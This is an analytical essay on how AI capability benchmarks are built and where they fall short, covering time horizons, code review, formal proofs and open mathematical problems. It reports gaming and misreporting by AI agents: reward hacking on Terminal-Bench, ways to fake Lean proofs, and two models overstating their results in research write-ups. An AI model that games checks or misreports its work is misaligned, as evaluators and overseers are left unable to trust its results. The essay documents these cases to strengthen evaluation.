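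An error that scales every time horizon equally doesn't change the doubling time. If METR's contractors were all 2.3 times slower than the right comparison group, Astra's horizon would fall from 40 hours to about 17, but every earlier horizon would shrink by the same factor. The line on the chart would move down without changing its slope. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. That error is too large for an employer deciding whether a model can do a two-day job, though someone forecasting the next few years can tolerate it.

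An error in the recorded human times that grows with task length would distort the measured growth in AI time horizons. This could have happened if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the times for easy ones, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR did this and has asked it for the data.

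Several other biases have a known direction, but they pull against each other:

- METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages. A task that defeats half the contractors is probably harder than the times of the successful half suggest. Taking failures into account raised horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis.
- The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than their labels, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR estimates that correcting for this could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.
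- The contractors don't know the project they are working on, so they take longer than an employee who does. METR compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours.

Timing more people would help, but it becomes expensive for week-long tasks. METR's tasks typically have about four human attempts each. For a 40-hour task, that is 160 hours of expert work, or $16,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Version 1.1 has 31 long tasks, and timing that many 40-hour tasks would cost almost $500,000. An expert who gives up on the fourth day still has to be paid but contributes no completion time.

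If METR's estimates of the noise are right, the average time of four paid, successful attempts at a task has an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 1.65 of the task's true length, compared with a factor of four for an expert's estimate.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with precise instructions and a result that a program can check. Most jobs depend on earlier conversations and on other people, and it's often unclear when the work is finished. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. METR therefore says that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any professional's daily work.

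METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other domains, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. In some fields, human time barely predicts whether models succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the two were only weakly related for video understanding, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor of success on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

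*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google published on their employees' use of AI. Faisal reports that Naam's adjusted estimate of the real-world horizon at 80% success is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, or about 6 and 9 hours.

The gap is large, but it doesn't directly test METR's measurements. Naam derived the longer horizons from the models' scores on another index, made by Epoch AI. He also used the 80% level, where METR's estimates depend most on the shape of the curve. Some of the jobs that employees give a model may be impossible as stated, and even a modest share of impossible jobs can greatly shorten the measured horizon. In the earlier example, the model with an 8-hour horizon had an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours. If 15% of its tasks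 were impossible, it would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would drop to about 20 minutes.

Still, such effects probably don't explain the whole gap. OpenAI itself reported in November that its models do less well on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Naam has good reason to warn against treating a horizon measured on tidy tasks as the length of job a model can take over at work.

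A time horizon also doesn't translate directly into faster research. To make that conversion, METR would need to know how long people take to complete tasks of each length with a model's help, which requires data such as screen recordings. METR examined research acceleration separately in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Human hours may stop being a useful unit for very long tasks, even if they are measured perfectly. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or models could split them. Cotra argues that most long projects are partly like this. One person has to keep all of a one-hour debugging job in mind, but a team can divide a month's work into pieces. If models could also divide work this way, a model that reliably finished 80-hour tasks might make progress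 on projects of almost any size. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

The opposite problem is that some tasks that take people a long time are easy for models because the instructions are exact. Cotra gives the example of writing a compiler, a program that turns code into a form the computer can run. In March, she thought models already had horizons of more than 100 hours on such tasks, while Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on METR's suite. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so that work that is easy to divide among people no longer counts as long. Timing whole teams would cost even more than timing individual experts.

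## What counts as proof that a task was done?

METR's time horizons depend on programs that mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. A benchmark designer who runs short of hard tasks can therefore keep the existing ones and raise the standard for success. For software, the standard can rise from passing hidden tests to approval by the project's maintainers, and then to a proof that the program is correct for every possible input. For mathematics, it can rise from a correct final answer to a full proof that experts accept, and then to a proof that a computer has checked line by line. The computer check rules out proofs that are persuasive but wrong, but someone must still have stated the task correctly.

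### Passing the tests without doing the task

Hidden tests run a program on a limited number of inputs, so a program that fails only on other inputs will pass. Agents also sometimes find a way to pass without doing the work. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* calls this reward hacking and defines it as exploiting a loophole to resolve a task without showing the ability the task is meant to measure. The most common loophole on Terminal-Bench is finding the solution on the internet.

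The team now gives such runs a score of zero. It also requires a full record of every passing run so others can check for shortcuts. Other designers try to remove the opportunity for shortcuts. MirrorCode, for example, tests a rebuilt program in a container without the original. All these measures work best against known loopholes.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A solution can pass the tests honestly and still be unwelcome, because tests don't show whether other developers can read the code and build on it. In its March 2026 study, METR measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or sets of code changes, for 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, the oldest of which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet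 and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted it or asked for changes and gave the main reason.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treats 68% as the best achievable result and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

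After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with hidden tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the average difference is 35 points.

The adjustment is fairly uncertain because it depends on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score of the model with a raw rate of 34% between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large enough to remain when it is included, and METR found a gap in all three projects.

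Whether the gap is growing matters more for measuring progress. METR estimates that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR includes only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The trend was reversed in scikit-learn. The study therefore gives good evidence that test scores overstate how much usable code models write, but very little evidence about whether they also overstate how fast models are improving.

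The reasons for rejection changed between models. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed them with poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. A chart of test scores would show Opus 4's improvement but largely miss Sonnet 4.5's.

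METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while a human contributor usually revises the patch after getting comments. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally run. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models because missing tests would often be a reason to reject a contribution. Nobody has repeated the study with models that score above 90% on SWE-bench Verified.

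### FrontierCode

Hiring maintainers to read every patch is too slow for a benchmark that has to grade each new model. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to record maintainers' judgment in advance. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The first version, from June 2026, has 150 tasks from 36 projects. Cognition reports scores for the full set, the 100 hardest tasks (Main) and the 50 hardest (Diamond).

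A patch has to solve the problem without breaking anything else, and it has to pass the project's formatting checks. FrontierCode also grades three things that SWE-bench ignores:

- Tests written by the agent must fail on the old, faulty code. This check alone would accept a test that always fails, so it's only useful if the same test passes on the new code.
- The patch must stay within its scope. The maintainer can limit which files it changes and how many lines it adds.
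- The code must follow the project's conventions and be readable. An AI model grades this against the maintainer's written criteria.

The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, meaning that failing them would stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Some warnings are several lines long. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the other lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text, so no ordinary test could catch this. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will be redirected. The maintainer counted this as a blocker, so Opus 4.8 failed the task.

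FrontierCode uses an AI model to adapt its tests to the agent's code so that they don't reject correct solutions. If the agent's function name differs from the one in the test, the model changes the name in the test and then runs it. This would have prevented SWE-bench's pylint task from rejecting correct solutions. However, a careless change to the test could let a wrong solution pass.

Each task writer had to test their own grading by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution and a failing score with a good but unusual one. Cognition says this reduced errors by 81%, but the launch post is inconsistent about what the figure means. In one place it is the reduction in wrongly accepted solutions compared with SWE-bench Pro, and in another it covers both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions compared with several benchmarks. The tasks are private, so outsiders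 can't easily check the figure.

At launch, Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on Diamond and 34.3% on Main. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on Main. The two Main scores aren't directly comparable as a measure of four months' progress, because the second comes from a revised version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, this version gives a run zero if the model consulted sources containing the solution, which should make high scores harder to get.

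In late October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the prompt reports a bug that also exists in a similar place, the agent should fix it in both. Cognition also corrects the projects' own fixes more often before using them as model answers, so the reference solution differs from the merged fix in 80% of the tasks, up from 60% in the first version.

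| Model | FrontierCode 1.1, Main | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

The new version separates the models much better. The six models in the table were within about 10 points of each other on the old version and are now spread over almost 28.

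Cognition has an interest in these results because it competes with the companies it grades. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promoted the company's model as being within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 at 64% less cost. The same post gives SWE-2 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 55.8%. The wider gap on Terminal-Bench might suggest that Cognition tuned SWE-2 to its own test, but the new table offers some evidence against that. SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and it led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old tasks and 6.2 on the new ones, so the extra training helped about equally on both. Cognition also published the new table although SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth among the eight models in it.

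Each rubric also reflects one maintainer's taste, which is a deeper problem. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. If FrontierCode's blockers depend as much on personal taste, many competent programmers would fail them too. Cognition could test this by having experienced developers who don't know the rubric do some of the tasks. Without this baseline, it's hard to say how much of the remaining 54 points comes from bad code and how much from disagreement with the maintainer.

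### From final answers to complete proofs

Mathematics benchmarks such as FrontierMath check only the final answer, which a model can guess or reach through errors that cancel out. Most research mathematics produces a proof rather than a short final answer, and someone who understands the subject has to read the proof to check it.

IMO-ProofBench (Luong et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) has 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts grade each proof on the Olympiad's scale of 0 to 7 points. The same team made a companion test of 400 problems with short answers. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 80.0% on the short answers and 65.7% on the harder half of the proofs. The best scores from other companies' models were 73.1% and 23.3%. The two tests use different problems, so part of the drop may reflect harder mathematics. Still, the gap between the leading models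 was much wider on proofs than on short answers, as it should be under a stricter standard. All these models are now more than a year old.

First Proof (2026) applied the standard to research. Eleven mathematicians posted ten questions that had come up in their own work. They had already proved the answers but not published them, and they kept their proofs encrypted for about a week. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia solved six of the ten according to most of the experts who read its proofs, though they disagreed about one of the six. OpenAI at first believed that six of its model's proofs were probably correct, but withdrew one after comments from the organisers and other mathematicians.

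The withdrawn proof shows the weakness of human grading. A false proof can be fluent and mostly right, with the error in one step that the author calls obvious. Finding that step can take a specialist days, and few people have the expertise to check any given problem. Ten problems are also far too few to tell whether a model that solves six is better than one that solves five.

### How reliable are AI graders?

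Benchmark designers increasingly use AI models to read and grade answers. Early results were poor. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues had experts grade several models' proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, then had two models grade the same proofs. The model graders gave credit for unjustified steps, and their scores were up to 20 times as high as the experts'.

Luong and colleagues did much better by giving their grader, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reference solution and marking guidelines with each proof. Across the models they tested, the grader's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones.

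These correlations support using the grader to rank models. They are weaker evidence that it marks single proofs correctly, because mistakes on individual proofs can average out over a whole test. They also don't rule out generous grading, since the correlation would still be 1 if the grader scored every model exactly ten points too high. Research questions are harder to grade this way because there may be no reference solution to give the grader.

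AI graders of code face the same limits. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the review that relied on AI agents found fewer broken tasks than the engineers' review, and ProgramBench's AI judges often disagreed about cheating. To limit these problems, FrontierCode uses AI graders only for matters that ordinary tests can't check, such as readability. Cognition hasn't published how often its AI graders agree with the maintainers on those matters.

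### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof without relying on a reader's judgment. In Lean, the proof checker most widely used in AI research, the theorem and every step of its proof are written in a formal language. A small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones or from a short list of axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. If any step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof, however convincing it may look.

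An agent can still try to pass without proving the theorem. It can replace the statement with an easier one, add the conclusion as a new axiom, or leave in "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system from Amazon Web Services that blocks all three. EasyProver freezes the statement before the agent starts, and a separate program then rejects any proof that contains "sorry" or uses an axiom outside an approved list.

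Scores depend on which axioms a proof may use. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) tests a system on 100 tasks from the VeriSoftBench benchmark. With Claude Opus 5 at low effort, the system solved all 100 under the benchmark's own rules, but only 89 of the proofs passed a stricter check that excluded disallowed axioms. At a higher effort level, 96 passed the stricter check.

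Frontier models now meet even this standard on most existing benchmarks. EasyProver, which uses Claude Fable 5 without extra training, proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of formal statements from an American competition for university students. It also proved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the model's achievement was to translate a very long argument into a form that a computer can check.

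### Programs that must be proved correct

The same method works for software. Someone writes a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must do, and the model has to prove that the program meets it. A proof that a sorting program is correct covers every possible list, whereas tests might check only a hundred.

But the proof guarantees only what the specification requires. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is short and valid, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The table shows what happens to the input [2, 1, 2] as the specification gains requirements.

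| Requirement added | A wrong output that still satisfies everything so far |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | [ ] |
| It is as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| It contains the same values as the input | [1, 1, 2] |
| Each value occurs as often as in the input | None |

Only the last requirement forces the program to return [1, 2, 2], and it makes the second and third unnecessary. Even this specification sets no limit on running time, so a program that took a year to sort a thousand numbers would pass.

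*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, guards against such gaps by testing the specifications themselves. One example is a program that removes one element from a list. Removing the third element of [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. The specification has to reject [1, 2, 4], which is too short, [2, 2, 4, 5], which changes an earlier element, and [1, 2, 4, 4], which gets a later one wrong. The median task has 12 of these negative tests. Tests like these would have exposed the flaws in the first three sorting specifications, provided that somebody had thought to include the incorrect outputs that those specifications accept.

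In 2025, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct programs for 72.6% of VERINA's tasks but found valid proofs for only 4.9%, with one attempt at each. In October 2026, EasyProver either proved the required statement or showed that it was false for all 189 tasks.

Better models explain part of the rise, and repeated feedback from Lean probably explains much of the rest. *Eureka* (2026) compares published results on VERINA. General-purpose models that wrote complete proofs without feedback solved 10.6% to 19.6% of the tasks, even with 128 attempts at each. Every agent system that revised its proofs after reading Lean's error messages solved at least 84.7%. The agents tend to use newer models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. But the results fit the pattern on MirrorCode, where agents could run most of the tests while they worked. Strict checks reject more wrong work, and agents can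 also use them to find exactly where they went wrong.

Proving theorems about programs has also become cheap. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports proofs of every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark of Rust programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The team behind the paper also verifies code for customers, but doesn't yet know how well the result carries over to that work, because those specifications have to be written from scratch.

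To get harder tasks, Ganguly and colleagues built AEGIS. They had agents solve competition problems in Rust and then translated the programs into Lean. Such programs can run out of space for a large number or read past the end of a list, and the proof has to rule out these errors. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. AEGIS also deliberately generates some false statements, which no system can prove, so if the sample includes any, the highest possible score is below 100%.

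### When the specification is wrong

AI models write the specifications in AEGIS, but people write them for most verified-code benchmarks. People get specifications wrong surprisingly often. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used agents based on three models to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean tasks. The agents found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the tasks. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

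CLEVER is unusual because the model has to write the specification as well as the program. It turns a plain English description into a formal specification, then has to prove that this is equivalent to a reference specification. If the reference is wrong, a model that understood the task can't pass. The same can happen if the description is vague, because there may be more than one reasonable way to formalize it.

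In one of the audit's runs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that the agents judged to be admissible readings of the description for 157 of the 161 tasks, but it could prove only 56 of them equivalent to the reference. Sosso and colleagues then asked it to write up to four readings of each remaining task, and 15 of the 290 new candidates matched the reference. Bad work can also pass an equivalence check, because any two specifications that no program could satisfy are equivalent, and a meaningless proof of that earns full marks.

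These faults kept CLEVER's scores low and had little to do with the models' ability. The original study's best systems completed 1 of the 161 tasks. In the audit, the best agents completed up to 59 tasks under the official rules, and up to 96% when Sosso and colleagues counted only tasks with sound premises. A reader who saw only the official score would have thought models were still bad at verified programming.

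The audit is also encouraging evidence about AI graders. An earlier study that ran automatic tests on the specifications had flagged only 18 of CLEVER's tasks. The agents flagged more than four times as many, and backed their objections with arguments or counterexamples that the creators could check. The creators' agreement shows that the agents raised few false alarms, but not how many errors they missed.

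Even with a sound specification, a failed proof attempt is ambiguous. *WybeCoder* (2026) uses both tests and proofs to evaluate programs for the same CLEVER and VERINA problems. As the agent makes more attempts, the share of programs that pass the tests quickly approaches 100%, but the share with a complete proof rises much more slowly. Some unproved programs may contain errors that the tests miss, while others may be correct but have proofs the agent hasn't found. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by also asking for a refutation (a proof that the program breaks its specification), as AEGIS does.

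## Can unsolved problems and open-ended research serve as tests?

A proof checker can grade a proof that no person has found, so benchmark designers can also set problems that are still open. An open problem has no answer key, so none can leak into training data. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) add in *FrontierMath Erdős* that solving one directly answers the question people care about, whether AI can advance a field of research. The solution is also valuable in itself. In 2026, AI systems and people working with them solved hundreds of open problems, but those successes are hard to turn into a measurement.

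### Problems with a checkable answer

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. *About FrontierMath* explains that working mathematicians propose the problems and an editorial board (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) sorts them into four tiers of importance. A problem in the lowest tier must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution to a problem in the highest tier would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

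The solution to each problem is typically an object that is hard to find but easy to check. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns filled with +1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, too many to try, but a program can quickly check a proposed grid by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows. Epoch AI has such a program, called a verifier, for each problem and sells access to the verifiers. OpenAI is the only buyer so far. Access to a verifier gives OpenAI less of an advantage than an answer key would, because an object that passes a sound verifier is a real solution.

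Epoch AI runs new flagship models four times on each problem, with web search and up to a million tokens of output per attempt. It retires a problem once an AI has solved it, so it doesn't report percentage scores.

The need for a checkable object excludes most of mathematics. In the board's commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Romik notes that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would fit the format but a proof would not. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis on November 20, working with internal Claude models. This benchmark could not have counted that result.

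Some of the 50 problems are probably impossible because the object doesn't exist or is too large to check. Epoch AI guesses that at least 10% of them are impossible, and probably less than 40%, so the maximum would be between 30 and 45 solved problems. Litt concludes that we will never know when the benchmark is saturated.

### The tally depends on the rules

According to a comment posted around August on the newsletter Understanding AI, AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones. Epoch AI has since changed how it assigns credit, so the figure is out of date.

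A tally of open problems solved by AI will understate progress if people think less of a problem once a model has solved it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that AI had solved a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried and failed to prove it several times. Brian expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal. But Epoch AI dropped the problem in July for not being notable enough, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath*. In March, it had removed another problem that AI had solved, because no solution to it would be publishable in its own right. Both decisions may have been correct.

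It is also hard to divide credit between people and models. In August, Huang and colleagues solved the problem of finding a polynomial with the symmetry group M23. They had used AI, and one of them said that "the boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear". Epoch AI recorded the problem as solved by humans. The next day, it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a team of three people and Claude had found. In September, it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. It suggested counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories, so AI's total can rise without any new solution.

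### The same budget for every model

FrontierMath Erdős, released in September, gives every model the same problems, tools and budget. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Bloom catalogues on a website. In August, 652 were open, ranging from famous conjectures to questions hardly anyone had tried to answer. Bloom chose 68 conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with no internet access and limits of $300 and 72 hours.

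GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Epoch AI also tested two older OpenAI models and Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1, which solved none. Because those four models all scored zero, their scores can't be used to rank them, as with a saturated benchmark. Astra's score of 3% has a standard error of two percentage points, so this run alone is weak evidence that Astra is better than the others. The repeat runs are stronger evidence, because Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four.

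The score also depends on the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but this didn't count because it cost $405, which was over the limit. With a limit of $500, its score would have been 50% higher. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the benchmark run cost roughly $20,000. Further attempts with larger budgets and different agent settings brought the total cost to over $220,000 and the number of solved conjectures to five.

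The Lean requirement probably hides some mathematical ability. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May was 18 pages long. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the written proof could cite.

The supply of problems is shrinking quickly. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them through a single OpenAI release. The solutions may enter the training data of later models, so Epoch AI can fairly compare those models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended. One new idea could also remove several problems at once, because seven of the conjectures concern the same type of number set and three more are competing answers to one question.

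The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so every problem is known to be solvable. First Proof (2026) reports that in October, ProofCouncil, which is built on Astra, solved nine of ten problems for $1,888, while Astra alone solved seven for $36. Each had solved two fewer in the previous round. Every round uses new problems to prevent contamination, so the scores may have risen because this round was easier. Thirty experts spent two days grading the solutions. At least one system solved each problem, so the next round will need harder ones.

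### Counting solved problems

Most AI solutions come from outside these benchmarks, and companies choose which ones to announce. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63% of the problems fully solved and has solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

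Unusually, OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried, about 4,000, so it fully solved about 6% of them. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement reported a 45% success rate. The two rates are comparable only if the problems were equally hard, and nobody can establish that for problems that are still open.

Companies often don't report failed attempts. OpenAI announced ten other results in August, each costing less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it didn't say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Knowing about the failures can considerably change how readers interpret the successes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems in which only 1% to 2% had succeeded.

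djbinder avoids the companies' choice of problems by starting from a ranking of open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The recent pace is at least 70 times the average for those 34 years.

Such a large jump is strong evidence that something changed in 2026. Selective reporting can't explain it, because a solution to one of the 100 most-discussed problems would have attracted attention in any year. But the count is a poor instrument for comparing models or tracking progress from month to month:

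- Each problem can be solved for the first time only once, so a later model can't take the same test. At the recent pace, the remaining 68 would last about a year, though they are probably harder than the ones already solved.
- The ranking measures how much people discuss a problem, which may differ from its difficulty. AI companies also have a reason to try famous problems first, because solving them brings publicity.
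- The count doesn't adjust for computing costs or human help, so a cheap autonomous proof and an expensive collaboration each add one.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems differently, by having AI models compare them in pairs and judge which is more important. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release includes apparent proofs for 90 of those 500. ProofAtlas lists 243 of the 500 as open with some special cases solved, so anyone counting solutions has to decide how much credit to give partial progress.

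A problem's difficulty often becomes clear only after someone has solved it. Bloom warns that mathematicians have often overestimated a problem's difficulty until a short, simple proof appeared. Sometimes a problem listed as open has already been solved. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" on Bloom's website, but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some of them had been solved years earlier.

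The counts are more useful for testing claims about what kind of mathematics AI can do. In his commentary for Epoch AI, Romik predicted that for at least a year, AI breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. But counterexamples settled only 78 of the 372 problems (21%) in OpenAI's October release, and one of the other proofs was 199 pages long. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

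### Records that can keep improving

The goal of some open problems is to beat the current record, so they can continue after the first success. One example is finding elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions in fractions. A geometric rule combines known solutions into new ones. The rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set. The curve y² = x³ − 2 has rank 1, because the solution x = 3, y = 5 generates all the others.

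Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank for a curve from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026. The ranks are given as "at least" because finding 32 independent solutions doesn't rule out more. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit, so this measure may never saturate.

But a higher record doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so part of the gain may come from more computing or a better-organised search. There is also no reason to think that going from 31 to 32 takes the same ability as going from 29 to 30. Epoch AI marks a record problem as solved once the first record is broken. It keeps testing models on the new target but no longer counts it as part of the benchmark, because mathematicians have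 usually put less work into breaking the newer record.

Records can also end abruptly. Until 2026, the exponent of matrix multiplication looked like a good long-term measure. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps, and decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowers it to 9/4, or 2.25. A second AI-generated proof in November showed that no method can do better, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent can therefore no longer measure progress, however much models improve.

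GPT-6 Astra ended another race to improve a record when it disproved the conjecture that cost $405 to resolve. The problem is to choose n whole numbers so that every subset has a different sum, while keeping the largest number, N, as small as possible. For n = 4, the powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 are slightly better because the largest is 7. Erdős conjectured that N divided by 2ⁿ can't fall below some fixed positive number. For powers of two the ratio is 0.5, and the best general construction had reached about 0.22. Astra proved that the ratio can be made as small as one likes, so there is no best constant left to find. Mathematicians can still ask how quickly the ratio can fall as n grows, but the old records can't be compared with answers to that question.

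### Research without a quick check

These problems are precisely stated, but much research starts with a vague aim, such as finding a better way to train a model. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested models on this kind of research by asking them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The score is the share of the human method's improvement that the model's method achieves. If the old method scored 50 points on some test and the human method 60, a model whose method scored 51.5 would get 15%. The score could exceed 100%, since the human method isn't necessarily the best possible.

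GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, so an evaluator who relied on the write-ups would have overrated the models. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores didn't measure their ability to invent a method. They still didn't fully solve the task, which suggests that the first two models may have needed more than the right idea. All these scores come from one research problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 might disappear on another.

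Some research has no numerical target, so experts have to judge it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. This fits METR's finding that its researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The original authors know the questions best, but they may also favour their own approach. First Proof reduces such bias by giving reviewers anonymised solutions. A similar review of AI and human papers on the same questions would be a stronger test. The study shows that agents can fail at such work, but two questions are too few to estimate how often.

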